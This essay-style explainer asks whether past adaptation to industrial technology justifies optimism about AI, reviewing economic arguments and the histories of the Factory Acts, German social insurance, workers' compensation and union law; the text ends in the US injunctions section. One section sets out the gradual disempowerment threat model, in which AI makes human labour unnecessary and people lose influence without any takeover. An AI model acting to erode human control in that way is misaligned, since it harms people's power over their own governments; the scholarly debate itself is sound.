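# Does the history of adapting to disruptive technology justify optimism about AI?

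## What is the argument from past adaptation?

The argument from past adaptation is that societies will adapt to artificial intelligence (AI) just as many adapted to earlier disruptive technologies. Industrial machinery, railroads, modern finance and broadcasting each upset the societies that adopted them, and many of those societies responded with labor law, social insurance, wider voting rights and public regulation. People who make the argument also conclude that ordinary people will keep their influence as AI spreads. They usually make it in response to warnings that AI will take away people's jobs or their control over government.

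Popular power is the ability of ordinary people to influence how governments rule them and how they fare in the economy, through votes, organization, law or refusing to cooperate. Part of this power rests on leverage, which people have because rulers and employers need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. A strike works through leverage, since a factory earns little while its workers stay home.

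An institutional adaptation is a lasting change in laws, public bodies or organized practice that people make in response to a disruption. Such changes rarely happen immediately. The adaptation lag is the time between a technology's wide use and the first effective institutional response to the harm it does. Even if the adaptation eventually succeeds, a lag of forty years lasts most of a person's working life.

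People usually compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which are used across most of the economy and keep improving. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) adds that such a technology often brings a new method of invention. Kishtainy thinks AI may belong in this class, and expects its full economic effect to take time and depend on policy choices.

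### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier technologies also threatened popular power.
2. Institutions responded, and popular power survived or grew.
3. AI is similar to those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So people should expect institutions to adapt to AI as well.

Few people dispute that machinery and railroads gave their owners new power over other people's lives. How well institutions responded is more open to argument, partly because Whig history, which presents the past as progress toward the present order, makes reforms look inevitable. But the argument depends mostly on whether AI is like earlier technologies, and nobody can judge that without knowing why institutions responded in the past. If parliaments passed protective laws mainly because they gathered evidence of harm and acted on it, then AI resembles steam in the relevant way, since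 officials can gather evidence about AI too. If governments instead made concessions because they needed workers and feared they would refuse to work, then what matters is whether rulers and employers will still need people once they have AI, and similarities in cost or range of uses don't help answer that.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. On employment, it found 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones. It then paired opposing arguments and sorted the underlying disagreements by type. Forecasts accounted for 47.8 percent of the disagreements, compared with the 18.9 percent expected from the mix of premises, while current facts accounted for 7.5 percent, compared with an expected 33.8 percent. The optimists relied on precedent,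 arguing that automating routine tasks moves people into more skilled work and that new jobs have replaced lost ones before. Some pessimists answered that AI can automate thinking itself, so new jobs will not make up for the losses this time. Guests on one podcast are an unusual sample of opinion, and jobs are a narrower subject than popular power. Still, the two camps mostly agree about the present and disagree about whether the past is a guide to the future.

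### Being better off and having power

Welfare, meaning how well people live, differs from power over the institutions that rule them. Wages, working hours, consumption and health measure welfare. Power depends on who can vote and whether the vote can remove a government, whether workers can organize and strike, and whether a court will enforce an ordinary person's claim against an employer or an official. For example, a government with large oil revenues could raise every household's income while banning opposition parties.

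Welfare and power often rose together in the industrial democracies, so they are easy to confuse. Power can also produce welfare, as when a union wins a raise. But one has sometimes risen while the other fell. The R Street Institute, a free-market policy organization in Washington, argues in an essay on AI and historical change that people gained free time but lost discretion over their working hours during the Second Industrial Revolution, the age of electricity and the combustion engine. A historian who measured only leisure would count that change as a success.

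Much optimistic writing focuses on whether technology improved people's welfare. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, has a headline to the effect that technology makes lives better. That may well be true of the past two centuries, but it doesn't establish whether people also kept a say in how they were governed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future, which it calls relative disempowerment, in which the gap becomes very wide. People keep substantial wealth, perhaps through capital ownership or a universal basic income, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. Growth figures look excellent throughout. Anyone who tested the argument from past adaptation against household income alone would count this outcome as a success.

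### Possible, likely or automatic

Writers who share the premises draw conclusions of very different strength. Some conclude only that adaptation is possible, meaning that societies have the means to preserve popular power if enough people use them. Others think adaptation is likely because existing institutions and habits favor it. Still others write as though it happens by itself.

The automatic version is mostly a claim about living standards. Michael Solon, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization, grants that workers in past American technological revolutions had to change jobs, but adds that "their income and consumption always rose". A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) concedes that AI will bring disparities in wealth and opportunity, but treats them as a normal part of progress. These claims support a conclusion about lasting popular power only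 if the reader also assumes that people who grow richer keep their influence. It is harder to add that assumption to Solon's argument, because Solon worries that a political reaction, of the kind Progressive movements mounted against industrialization, could impair America's embrace of the new technology. On that view, the regulation that others count as successful adaptation looks more like a hazard.

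Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also written for Cato, comes closer to saying that adaptation is likely. Huddleston thinks people have already found better answers to worries about AI than shutting down innovation, and that these answers balance the risks while letting the technology advance.

The R Street essay is more careful, and its optimism depends on how deeply AI changes daily life. It contrasts two fictional Americans. Thomas Avery, born in 1865, grows up with mules and an open cooking fire and dies in 1945 in a world of electric light, air travel and the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez, born in 1945, also sees great change before she dies in 2025, but she lives her whole life among cars, big corporations and the same political institutions. The essay argues that if AI brings the kind of change Gonzalez saw, "the script already exists", and limited regulation,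 strong research universities, markets and the rule of law may be enough. If AI remakes the basic patterns of life within one lifetime, as happened to Avery, the old tools may fail and societies will need new thinking.

R Street looks for three signs of that deeper change: the reversal of basic social assumptions, a reordering of daily time and a new role for the state. It finds none of them yet in evidence up to 2025. As a reason to expect a response, it cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that expanding markets provoke a counter-movement for social protection. It advises lawmakers to be humble and patient, and endorses the moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. But patience lengthens the adaptation lag, and R Street itself warns that a deep shift might look like software updates and small changes in workflow,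 so lawmakers could miss it while they waited.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed account, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later restatement of it. "Normal" does not mean minor; they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between a new capability and its effect on society. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and then organizations and laws change to fit. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, late in the chain, so individuals, firms and policymakers get many chances to shape them. In medicine, for example, malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of devices all stand between a chatbot and a reckless treatment.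 Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. (They call the chances to intervene "points of leverage", a different sense of the word from the influence people have because others need them.)

They do not promise a good result. They call the framework "as much a prescription as a prediction" and stress that human and political choices could produce radically different futures. They also grant that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems build better versions of themselves. So they belong mainly with those who think adaptation is possible, though they lean toward thinking it likely because they expect the effects to come slowly.

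*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the framework's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, but that doesn't address the framework's reasoning. A harder problem is that an agency that takes decades to adopt a useful tool may take as long to restrain a harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, as an example of how hard organizations are to reform. People also have unequal chances to intervene. An employer decides whether to deploy a system, while employees may have a say only through a union or a law, if there is one.

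### Who made the gains broad?

In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) doubts that AI will bring a boom, but thinks the United States would know how to spread the gains if it did. From 1947 to 1973, American productivity grew by about 3.0 percent a year, and most people's wages and living standards rose quickly without mass unemployment. Baker credits institutions, especially unions, for these widely shared gains. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, and the minimum wage rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968. If it had kept pace since then, it would now be close to $28 an hour, above the current median wage.

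Baker therefore proposes a higher minimum wage, arbitration when an employer stalls over a first union contract, and shorter hours if AI does reduce the need for labor. Shorter hours would spread the same work over more jobs, since 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week involve as much work as 300 million at 20.

This history is good evidence that productivity gains can be shared, but much weaker evidence that they will be. Just over 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States now belong to unions. Baker blames the law for the decline, above all the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted union contracts, and the trivial penalties for employers who fire organizers. Canada has a similar economy and culture but saw nothing like the same decline. So the United States largely stopped sharing productivity gains even though it knew how. Baker calls sharing the wealth "the easy part",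 which is fair as a description of designing the policy, but someone still needs the power to enact it.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject the "productivity bandwagon," the belief that better machines automatically raise wages. In their account, wages rise with productivity only if the technology makes employers want more workers, for instance by creating new tasks, and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Pure automation lets employers manage with fewer workers. Owners and inventors choose which kind of technology to build, and an elite that faces no opposition tends to choose for its own benefit. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that industrial societies shared the gains broadly only after workers and citizens organized, challenged those choices and forced elites to accept different terms.

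This third view, unlike confidence or despair, holds that adaptation is possible and has happened, but that the record gives no reason to expect it from people who do not fight for it. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, takes a similar view of the present. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss Merchant's interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Merchant sees in them a centuries-old struggle in which employers use new technology to weaken workers' position. Anyone who accepts this reading and makes a forecast about AI also has to predict who will organize and what they will be able to withhold.

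### The challenge of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues dispute the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. They argue that institutions served people because they needed them. People influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from the fact that economies, states and cultures cannot run without human work and thought. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people necessary elsewhere. If AI can do nearly everything people do, that dependence fades, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their force. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that people would then lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any sudden takeover. On this account, the past successes are real, but they depended on institutions needing people, which AI may change.

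Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, strike and demand laws, and their opponents organize in turn. Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Hollywood writers who bargained over AI in 2023, and notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of automation. Countries will also differ, and the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may absorb shocks that other places would not.

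The omission matters, since a scenario in which billions of people lose their influence without serious opposition looks incomplete. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that firms profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion in its favor. In Jedlička's examples, the writers who went on strike had leverage because studios needed scripts. AI could also weaken any correction that depends on such leverage, so evidence that people will resist is not yet evidence that they will succeed.

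Societies have often corrected course after a disruptive technology, but Jedlička sees no assurance that they will be as fortunate with machines that think better than people do. Jedlička argues that the future could branch in several ways, some of which end in disempowerment much as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, and accepts that a government that crushes a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging from the successes because the failures are missing from view.

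## How did industrial societies come to protect workers and the poor?

Britain industrialized first, and for several decades most of its workers gained little from the new machines. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

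Allen explains both phases with a model of investment. New technology made capital more valuable, so profits grew from about a fifth of national income in the late eighteenth century to over two-fifths by the mid-nineteenth. Owners invested part of these profits in more mills and machines. After several decades the stock of capital caught up with what the technology required, and wages then rose along with productivity. The model includes no unions, laws or votes, so even if Allen's figures are right, the later rise in wages doesn't prove that institutions adapted.

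In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson apply their argument about bargaining power to the same decades. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

### Did wages really stagnate?

Allen's wage figures are based on Charles Feinstein's index of earnings and prices. Gregory Clark built a different price index and found that real wages rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean wages roughly kept pace with output. Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than most historians believe, which would mean workers gained the most. Allen replies that some of Clark's price data are better than Feinstein's and some worse, and that even Clark's series contains a pause in wage growth.

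In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) first corrects the 46 percent figure to 39 percent, then combines Allen's wage data with newer estimates of output. On these estimates, output per worker rose by about 16 percent from 1770 to 1820, and real earnings rose by about 12 percent. The gap widened afterward, but by 1840 output per worker had grown only 1.6 times as much as earnings since 1770, and the gap narrowed by 1850.

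Crafts also finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed. Living standards could still grow slowly because workers did not mainly buy what they made. Cotton cloth, much of it for export, quickly became cheap, but food and rent did not. Profits took a larger share of income, mostly at the expense of landlords. Crafts adds that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as Britain's would have reduced real wages by about a quarter.

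In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used research of this kind to argue against pessimism about AI. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* argues that the story of a fifty-year wait is contested at best. It points to war debts, bad harvests and productivity growth of less than 0.4 percent a year, which left little new output for workers or owners. It also attacks Marx and Engels at length, but that criticism has no bearing on the wage data.

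ITIF is right that the record does not show owners taking nearly everything. But wages still rose slowly, because productivity growth was low. The dispute is also about averages, and some workers did far worse than the average.

### The weavers and the Luddites

The mechanization of spinning at first made handloom weavers prosperous. Acemoglu and Johnson recount that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving at home because it was easy to learn and needed little equipment. This is the kind of adjustment optimists expect, and it worked for about twenty years.

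Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, while factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. The average fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. Few weavers could move to a factory, because power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, when there were some 240,000 handloom weavers.

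Power looms explain only part of the fall in weavers' pay. Britain had just 2,400 of them in 1813, when pay had already been falling for years, so the wartime slump and new workers crowding into the trade must have contributed. But as looms spread, to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, they ended any chance that pay would recover. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but withdrew that view in print two years later.

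Some textile workers had already tried force. The Luddites, who signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines in three regions in 1811 and 1812. Randall (2006) explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’* that their grievances differed. Knitters around Nottingham objected mainly to falling piece rates and to having to make cheap stockings cut from wide cloth. Yorkshire cloth finishers opposed shearing frames, and Lancashire weavers opposed steam looms. Around Nottingham, breaking frames was an old way of bargaining, because hosiers rented out costly frames that they could not guard. It worked for a few months. In March 1811 hosiers met and recommended a return to the old prices, but the agreement broke down before winter.

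The Luddites had leverage over individual owners, but they could not withstand the troops the government sent. Randall cites an estimate that perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militiamen were available against them by the spring of 1812. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. In Lancashire, rioters burned down a mill with some 170 steam looms but won no concessions on how such looms were used.

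Many weavers began to demand the vote. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people.

### The Factory Acts

Parliament began to protect one group early, children in cotton mills. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 barred apprentices, many of them orphans, from working at night or for more than 12 hours a day, and required employers to give them some schooling. Its sponsor, Sir Robert Peel, owned mills. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* identifies enforcement as the Act's main weakness. Local magistrates appointed unpaid visitors, often a justice of the peace and a clergyman, who tended to know the mill owners socially. Joanna Innes, a historian at Oxford, writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments declined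 and the visitors rarely reported.

The Cotton Mills Act of 1819 banned cotton mills from employing children under nine and limited everyone under 16 to 12 hours of work a day, but it too lacked effective enforcement.

The Factory Act of 1833 extended regulation to most other textile mills. It banned night work for everyone under 18 and capped the working day at 12 hours for those aged 13 to 17. Children under 13 had to attend school and could work no more than 48 hours a week and, according to the text in Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833*, nine hours a day. Most of these rules resembled earlier ones, but the Act also created four salaried inspectors who answered to the central government rather than local magistrates. They could enter any mill whenever it was running, question workers under oath, issue binding rules and hear cases themselves. They also had to report every year,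 so ministers no longer depended on owners or campaigners for evidence.

According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, four inspectors could not police some 4,000 mills, and evasion was common. But Britain now had officials whose duty was to notice evasion, and later laws built on their office. An 1844 Act required owners to fence dangerous machinery and limited women to 12 hours of work a day. An 1847 Act set a ten-hour day for women and for young people aged 13 to 18, though Parliament had to pass further laws because owners exploited the definition of a working day. In 1867 Parliament extended the rules to factories with at least 50 workers in all industries, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*.

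The women and children whom these laws protected could not vote, and neither could most of their fathers. They relied on reforming members of Parliament such as Lord Ashley, some mill owners, and a mass campaign for the ten-hour day that borrowed arguments from the antislavery movement. Such protection improved people's lives but gave them no say over later laws.

### Poor relief, public health and schools

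Parliament made life harder for the poor a year after it created the inspectors. Under the old Poor Law, many parishes had supplemented low wages or given people money and food at home. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, known as the New Poor Law, aimed to help able-bodied people only if they entered a workhouse. Under its principle of "less eligibility", conditions inside had to be worse than those of the poorest independent laborer, to deter anyone who could manage without help. Workhouses separated husbands from wives and parents from children. Many northern districts resisted and continued to pay relief at home, but spending on relief fell from roughly 2 percent of national output to closer to 1 percent within about a decade.

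The same Parliament that protected factory children did this, and it was the first to sit after the Reform Act of 1832 had given more people the right to vote. The economic historian Peter Lindert connects the two. The new voters were mostly middle-class property owners, who paid the local taxes that funded relief and had little prospect of needing it, so giving them more power left people who did need it worse off. Anyone who received poor relief also generally lost the right to vote, a rule that lasted until 1918.

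Public health improved slowly. The population of several textile towns more than doubled between 1801 and 1831, and in parts of Manchester 33 privies served more than 7,000 people. The Public Health Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up boards of health but seldom compelled them to. Parliament did not place firm duties for water, sewers and drainage on every local authority until 1875.

Schooling followed a similar course. The 1833 Act had required lessons for factory children but provided no money for teaching. In 1870 Parliament let districts elect school boards, and women who paid local taxes could vote for them. In 1880 it made school attendance compulsory up to the age of ten.

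### German social insurance

Germany built the first national system of social insurance, and it is the clearest case of a government granting workers welfare without giving them political power. In 1878, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck pushed through a law banning the organizations of the Social Democrats, the country's socialist party. When the ban failed to destroy the movement, he turned to social insurance.

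Germany's law of 1883 required many industrial workers to insure themselves against sickness. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers one-third, according to Deutschlandmuseum. Sick workers received free treatment and half pay for up to 13 weeks. Employers alone paid for the accident insurance introduced in 1884. Under the law of 1889, workers, employers and the state shared the cost of disability and old-age pensions. The old-age pension began at 70, and few workers lived to collect it. At first, only about 10 percent of the population had health insurance, according to *The German healthcare system*, and Country Studies' *Social Insurance and Welfare Programs* describes those covered as the top segments of the blue-collar working class.

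Bismarck was open about the purpose of his reforms, telling the English writer William Dawson, "My idea was to bribe the working classes." The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, quotes the remark. In the same conversation, Bismarck said it was immoral to profit from human misfortune, so his motive may not have been purely cynical. But he was determined that his government, not the Social Democrats, get the credit for accident insurance. Many socialists recognized the strategy at the time. Jacobin's *Why the Early German Socialists Opposed the World’s First Modern Welfare State* (2019), written from the left, describes it as combining reform with bans on the Social Democratic party and attacks on strikers.

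The insurance failed as a bribe to German workers. The Social Democrats won more votes than any other party in 1890, the year the ban on the party lapsed, and by 1912 they had the most seats in the national parliament, the Reichstag. They still could not form a government, because the emperor chose the chancellor, whom the Reichstag could not dismiss. German workers had better insurance than British workers but less control over who governed them.

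Bismarck's sickness insurance gave the Social Democrats a small foothold that he had not intended. Because workers paid two-thirds of the contributions, they elected two-thirds of the representatives in many local funds, and Social Democrats came to run some of these funds.

### The British reforms of 1906 to 1911

By 1901 every country in Western Europe had at least one state program of health insurance, accident insurance or old-age pensions, according to *The Earliest History of the Evolution of Social States*. In Britain, an 1897 Act already required employers to compensate injured workers. The Liberal government elected in 1905–06 went much further, allowing local authorities to provide school meals in 1906 and introducing old-age pensions in 1908. The pensions paid up to five shillings a week to people over 70 with low incomes. They were funded from general taxation, so pensioners did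 not need to have contributed, and the law stated that pensioners would keep the right to vote.

The National Insurance Act of 1911 borrowed more from Germany. For health insurance, a male worker paid fourpence a week, the employer threepence and the state twopence. A separate scheme insured about 2.25 million workers against unemployment, mostly in trades such as construction and shipbuilding where work was irregular.

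British politics differed from Germany's. About 60 percent of British men could now vote, and the Liberals were competing with the young Labour Party for workers' votes. When the House of Lords rejected the 1909 budget, which taxed the wealthy partly to pay for pensions, the government fought two elections over it and then ended the Lords' veto on money bills. In Britain, better protection came with a shift of power toward the elected House of Commons, although women still could not vote in national elections.

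### Why American employers accepted compensation

In the United States around 1900, an injured worker usually had to sue and prove the employer negligent to get compensation. Employers had strong defenses. They could argue that the worker had knowingly accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker had been partly at fault. Many injured workers received nothing. Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with fixed payments for accidents at work, whoever was to blame, and most states adopted it between 1911 and 1920.

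Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, argue that employers supported a law that made them pay more because the old system had become unpredictable. Unions had pressed states to restrict the three defenses, and the number of states with such laws for industries other than railroads rose from 7 in 1900 to 23 in 1911. The number of workplace accident cases heard by state supreme courts roughly tripled over the same period. A fixed schedule of payments was easier to budget for than an occasional large jury award. Employers could not arrange this privately because courts would not enforce contracts, signed before an accident, in which workers gave up the right to sue.

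Employers also passed much of the cost on to workers. Nonunion coal miners' wages fell enough to offset the full value of the new benefits, while union miners' wages fell much less. Nonunion workers may still have gained, since they had found it hard to buy accident insurance themselves. Insurers gained too, as their workers' compensation premiums rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920.

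Workers' compensation made all the main parties better off, but employers wanted it largely because workers' lawsuits had become a greater threat. Workers received more money but gave up the right to sue for negligence. The generosity of the new system then depended on politics. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* found that employers in dangerous industries held benefits down and organized labor pushed them up.

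### The Social Security Act and its exclusions

National insurance against old age and unemployment came only after the Great Depression. The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions funded by equal payroll taxes on workers and employers. It also set up unemployment insurance through the states and gave them grants to support the elderly poor and children without a breadwinner. Monthly pensions began in 1940.

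Congress left farm laborers and domestic servants out of both insurance programs. By the usual estimate, this excluded about two-thirds of Black workers and roughly a quarter of white workers. Some historians argue that southern members of Congress wanted to keep Black labor cheap and dependent. Others point out that Treasury officials asked for the exclusions because they doubted they could collect payroll taxes from millions of farms and households. Whichever motive mattered more, southern states kept most of the excluded Black workers from voting, so these workers could do little to punish a representative who left them out. Congress brought most farm and domestic workers into the pension system in the 1950s.

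### Social spending and the vote

For most of this period governments spent very little on welfare. *Growing Public* (Lindert, 2004) estimates tax-funded social spending, which includes poor relief, pensions, health and unemployment benefits but not schools, at about 0.9 percent of output in Britain, 0.5 percent in Germany and 0.3 percent in the United States in 1880. Germany was still near 0.6 percent in 1900, because workers and employers paid for most of Bismarck's insurance through contributions. By 1910 Britain had reached 1.4 percent and the United States 0.6 percent. The median across the richer countries was still below 2 percent in 1930, then rose to about 10 percent in 1960 and 20 percent in 1980.

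Lindert finds that before 1930, countries spent more on social programs where a larger share of adults, including women, voted. Parliamentary states that restricted the vote to an elite spent no more than autocracies. Countries with older populations also spent more, so voting rights were not the only cause, and a correlation across a few dozen countries can't show whether wider voting came before higher spending. But the pattern fits British history, where a Parliament of property owners cut poor relief and a later one with many working-class voters introduced pensions.

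### How long each measure took

The adaptation lag depends heavily on the starting date. For Britain, 1788 is a reasonable choice, since spinning factories employed about 60,000 people by then. The table uses 1850 for Germany and 1870 for the United States as rough dates for when industrial machinery became widespread.

| Measure | Counting from | Law passed | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection, Britain | 1788 | 1833 | 45 |
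| Ten-hour day for women and young people, Britain | 1788 | 1847 | 59 |
| Compulsory public health duties, Britain | 1788 | 1875 | 87 |
| Compulsory schooling, Britain | 1788 | 1880 | 92 |
| Accident compensation, Britain | 1788 | 1897 | 109 |
| Old-age pensions, Britain | 1788 | 1908 | 120 |
| Health and unemployment insurance, Britain | 1788 | 1911 | 123 |
| Sickness insurance, Germany | 1850 | 1883 | 33 |
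| Accident insurance, Germany | 1850 | 1884 | 34 |
| Old-age and disability insurance, Germany | 1850 | 1889 | 39 |
| Workers' compensation, first lasting US state laws | 1870 | 1911 | 41 |
| Social Security, United States | 1870 | 1935 | 65 |

The table omits the Factory Acts of 1802 and 1819, which would give lags of only 14 and 31 years, because hardly anyone enforced them. A child who entered a spinning mill at nine in 1788 was 54 when Parliament created the factory inspectors. The table also leaves out the New Poor Law, which reduced protection, and the handloom weavers. A select committee took evidence on the weavers' poverty in 1835, but Parliament never regulated their pay, and the trade slowly died out.

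## How did trade unions become legal and strong?

Handloom weavers could not easily bargain for themselves, because the authorities treated an agreement among workers to demand higher pay as a crime. In 1812 Scottish weavers persuaded magistrates to approve a list of wage rates, and tens of thousands of weavers went on strike when employers refused to pay those rates. The authorities jailed the organizers for "combination", the legal term for such an agreement. Trade unions gained a secure place in British law only in 1906, almost 120 years after spinning factories became common, and in American law only in the 1930s.

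### From crime to legal association in Britain

Parliament passed the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 when it feared that revolution would spread from France. Judges could already punish workers who joined together to raise wages or shorten hours, but trials were slow. The 1799 Act let a single magistrate jail such workers for up to three months without a jury. The 1800 Act required two magistrates, barred employers from judging cases in their own trade, and added a system of arbitration. It also banned combinations of employers, but the only penalty was a fine, which officials hardly ever imposed.

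Workers faced longer sentences for conspiracy, a crime under judge-made common law. Two or more people could commit it by agreeing to do something that each could lawfully do alone. For example, ten printers could go to prison for agreeing to refuse low pay, though each was free to refuse it.

In 1824 the tailor Francis Place and the member of Parliament Joseph Hume persuaded Parliament to repeal the Combination Acts and protect unions from conspiracy charges. Place expected unions to fade away once workers were free to form them, but a wave of strikes followed, and in 1825 Parliament narrowed these protections. Workers could still combine over wages and hours, but they again risked a conspiracy charge if they did so for other purposes, such as keeping nonmembers out of a workshop. The 1825 Act also punished "molestation" and "obstruction", vague words that judges could apply to most picketing.

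Prosecutors could also use unrelated laws against unions. In 1833 farm laborers at Tolpuddle, in Dorset, formed a union after employers cut their wages, and new members swore an oath of secrecy. The union was legal, but prosecutors charged six of the men under a 1797 law against secret oaths, which Parliament had passed after naval mutinies. In March 1834 a judge sentenced them to seven years' transportation to Australia. The government pardoned them in 1836 after large protests.

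Even a union that avoided prosecution had trouble protecting its money. Under the doctrine of restraint of trade, courts refused to enforce agreements that limited competition, including union rules, which limited the terms on which members would work. In *Hornby v. Close* (1867), judges therefore refused to help the Boilermakers' Society recover £24 that a branch treasurer had kept. The Trade Union Act of 1871 ended this problem by declaring that a union's purposes were not unlawful merely because they restrained trade, and by allowing unions to register and to defend their property in court.

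A separate law passed on the same day kept the penalties for picketing, and conspiracy charges continued. In 1872 a judge sentenced five London gas stokers to a year in prison for organizing a strike. Parliament removed that threat with the Conspiracy and Protection of Property Act of 1875. Under the Act, workers who acted together in a trade dispute were guilty of criminal conspiracy only if the act would have been a crime for one person alone. The Act also allowed pickets to stand peacefully outside a workplace to give or obtain information.

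Another law of 1875, the Employers and Workmen Act, made breach of an employment contract a purely civil matter. Until then, a worker who quit early could go to prison, while an employer who broke the same contract could only be ordered to pay money. Courts in England and Wales had heard roughly 10,000 prosecutions of workers for breach of contract a year. Many urban working men had gained the vote in 1867, and unions had campaigned against candidates who supported the old penalties.

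### Taff Vale and the Trade Disputes Act

Employers then relied more on lawsuits for damages. In August 1900 railway workers struck on the Taff Vale line in south Wales, and the company sued their union for its losses. Most lawyers had assumed that nobody could sue a union as a body, because it was not a corporation. In July 1901 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the company could. The union paid £23,000 in damages and large legal costs. Strikes remained legal, but a large strike could now bankrupt the union that called it.

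Many unions concluded that they needed their own members of Parliament. Within two years, the number of union members affiliated to the Labour Representation Committee, the forerunner of the Labour Party, more than doubled. Its candidates won 29 seats in the 1906 election, and many Liberals had also promised to reverse the judgment. The Trade Disputes Act of 1906 stopped courts from hearing claims for damages against unions over civil wrongs. It also protected people who, during a dispute, persuaded others to break their employment contracts.

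British unions grew from about 2 million members in 1901 to more than 8 million in 1920. The 1906 Act was not the only cause, since the war economy's need for labor also contributed. The Act gave unions only immunity from lawsuits. Employers could still refuse to talk to a union, and workers had to make them lose money for refusing.

### Injunctions in the United States

American judges inherited the English law of conspiracy and used it against unions from 1806, when a Philadelphia jury convicted a group of shoemakers. *Commonwealth v. Hunt*, decided by the highest court of Massachusetts in 1842, was the turning point. Boston bootmakers had refused to work for anyone who employed a nonmember. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw threw out their convictions, reasoning that a combination of workers was criminal only if its purpose or means were criminal. Courts elsewhere did not have to follow the ruling,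 but many came to accept that unions were lawful in themselves.

Employers found a faster remedy in the injunction, a judge's order to stop doing something. A judge could issue one within hours, often after hearing only the employer's side, and could jail people for contempt of court, without a jury trial, if they disobeyed it.

The Pullman strike of 1894 made the injunction famous. The Pullman company, which built railroad sleeping cars, cut wages but not the rents in its company town. Members of the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, and railroad traffic stopped across much of the country. The federal government got an injunction barring the union's leaders from encouraging the boycott, partly on the ground that it obstructed the mail. President Grover Cleveland sent troops, and Debs went to jail for six months. The Supreme Court upheld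 the sentence unanimously in 1895.

Judges also used the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business monopolies, to treat boycotts as restraints of trade. Under the act, a hat manufacturer in Danbury, Connecticut, won about $250,000 in damages from individual union members, some of whom risked losing their homes. Congress tried to exempt unions in 1914, but the Supreme Court read the exemption so narrowly that it had little effect.

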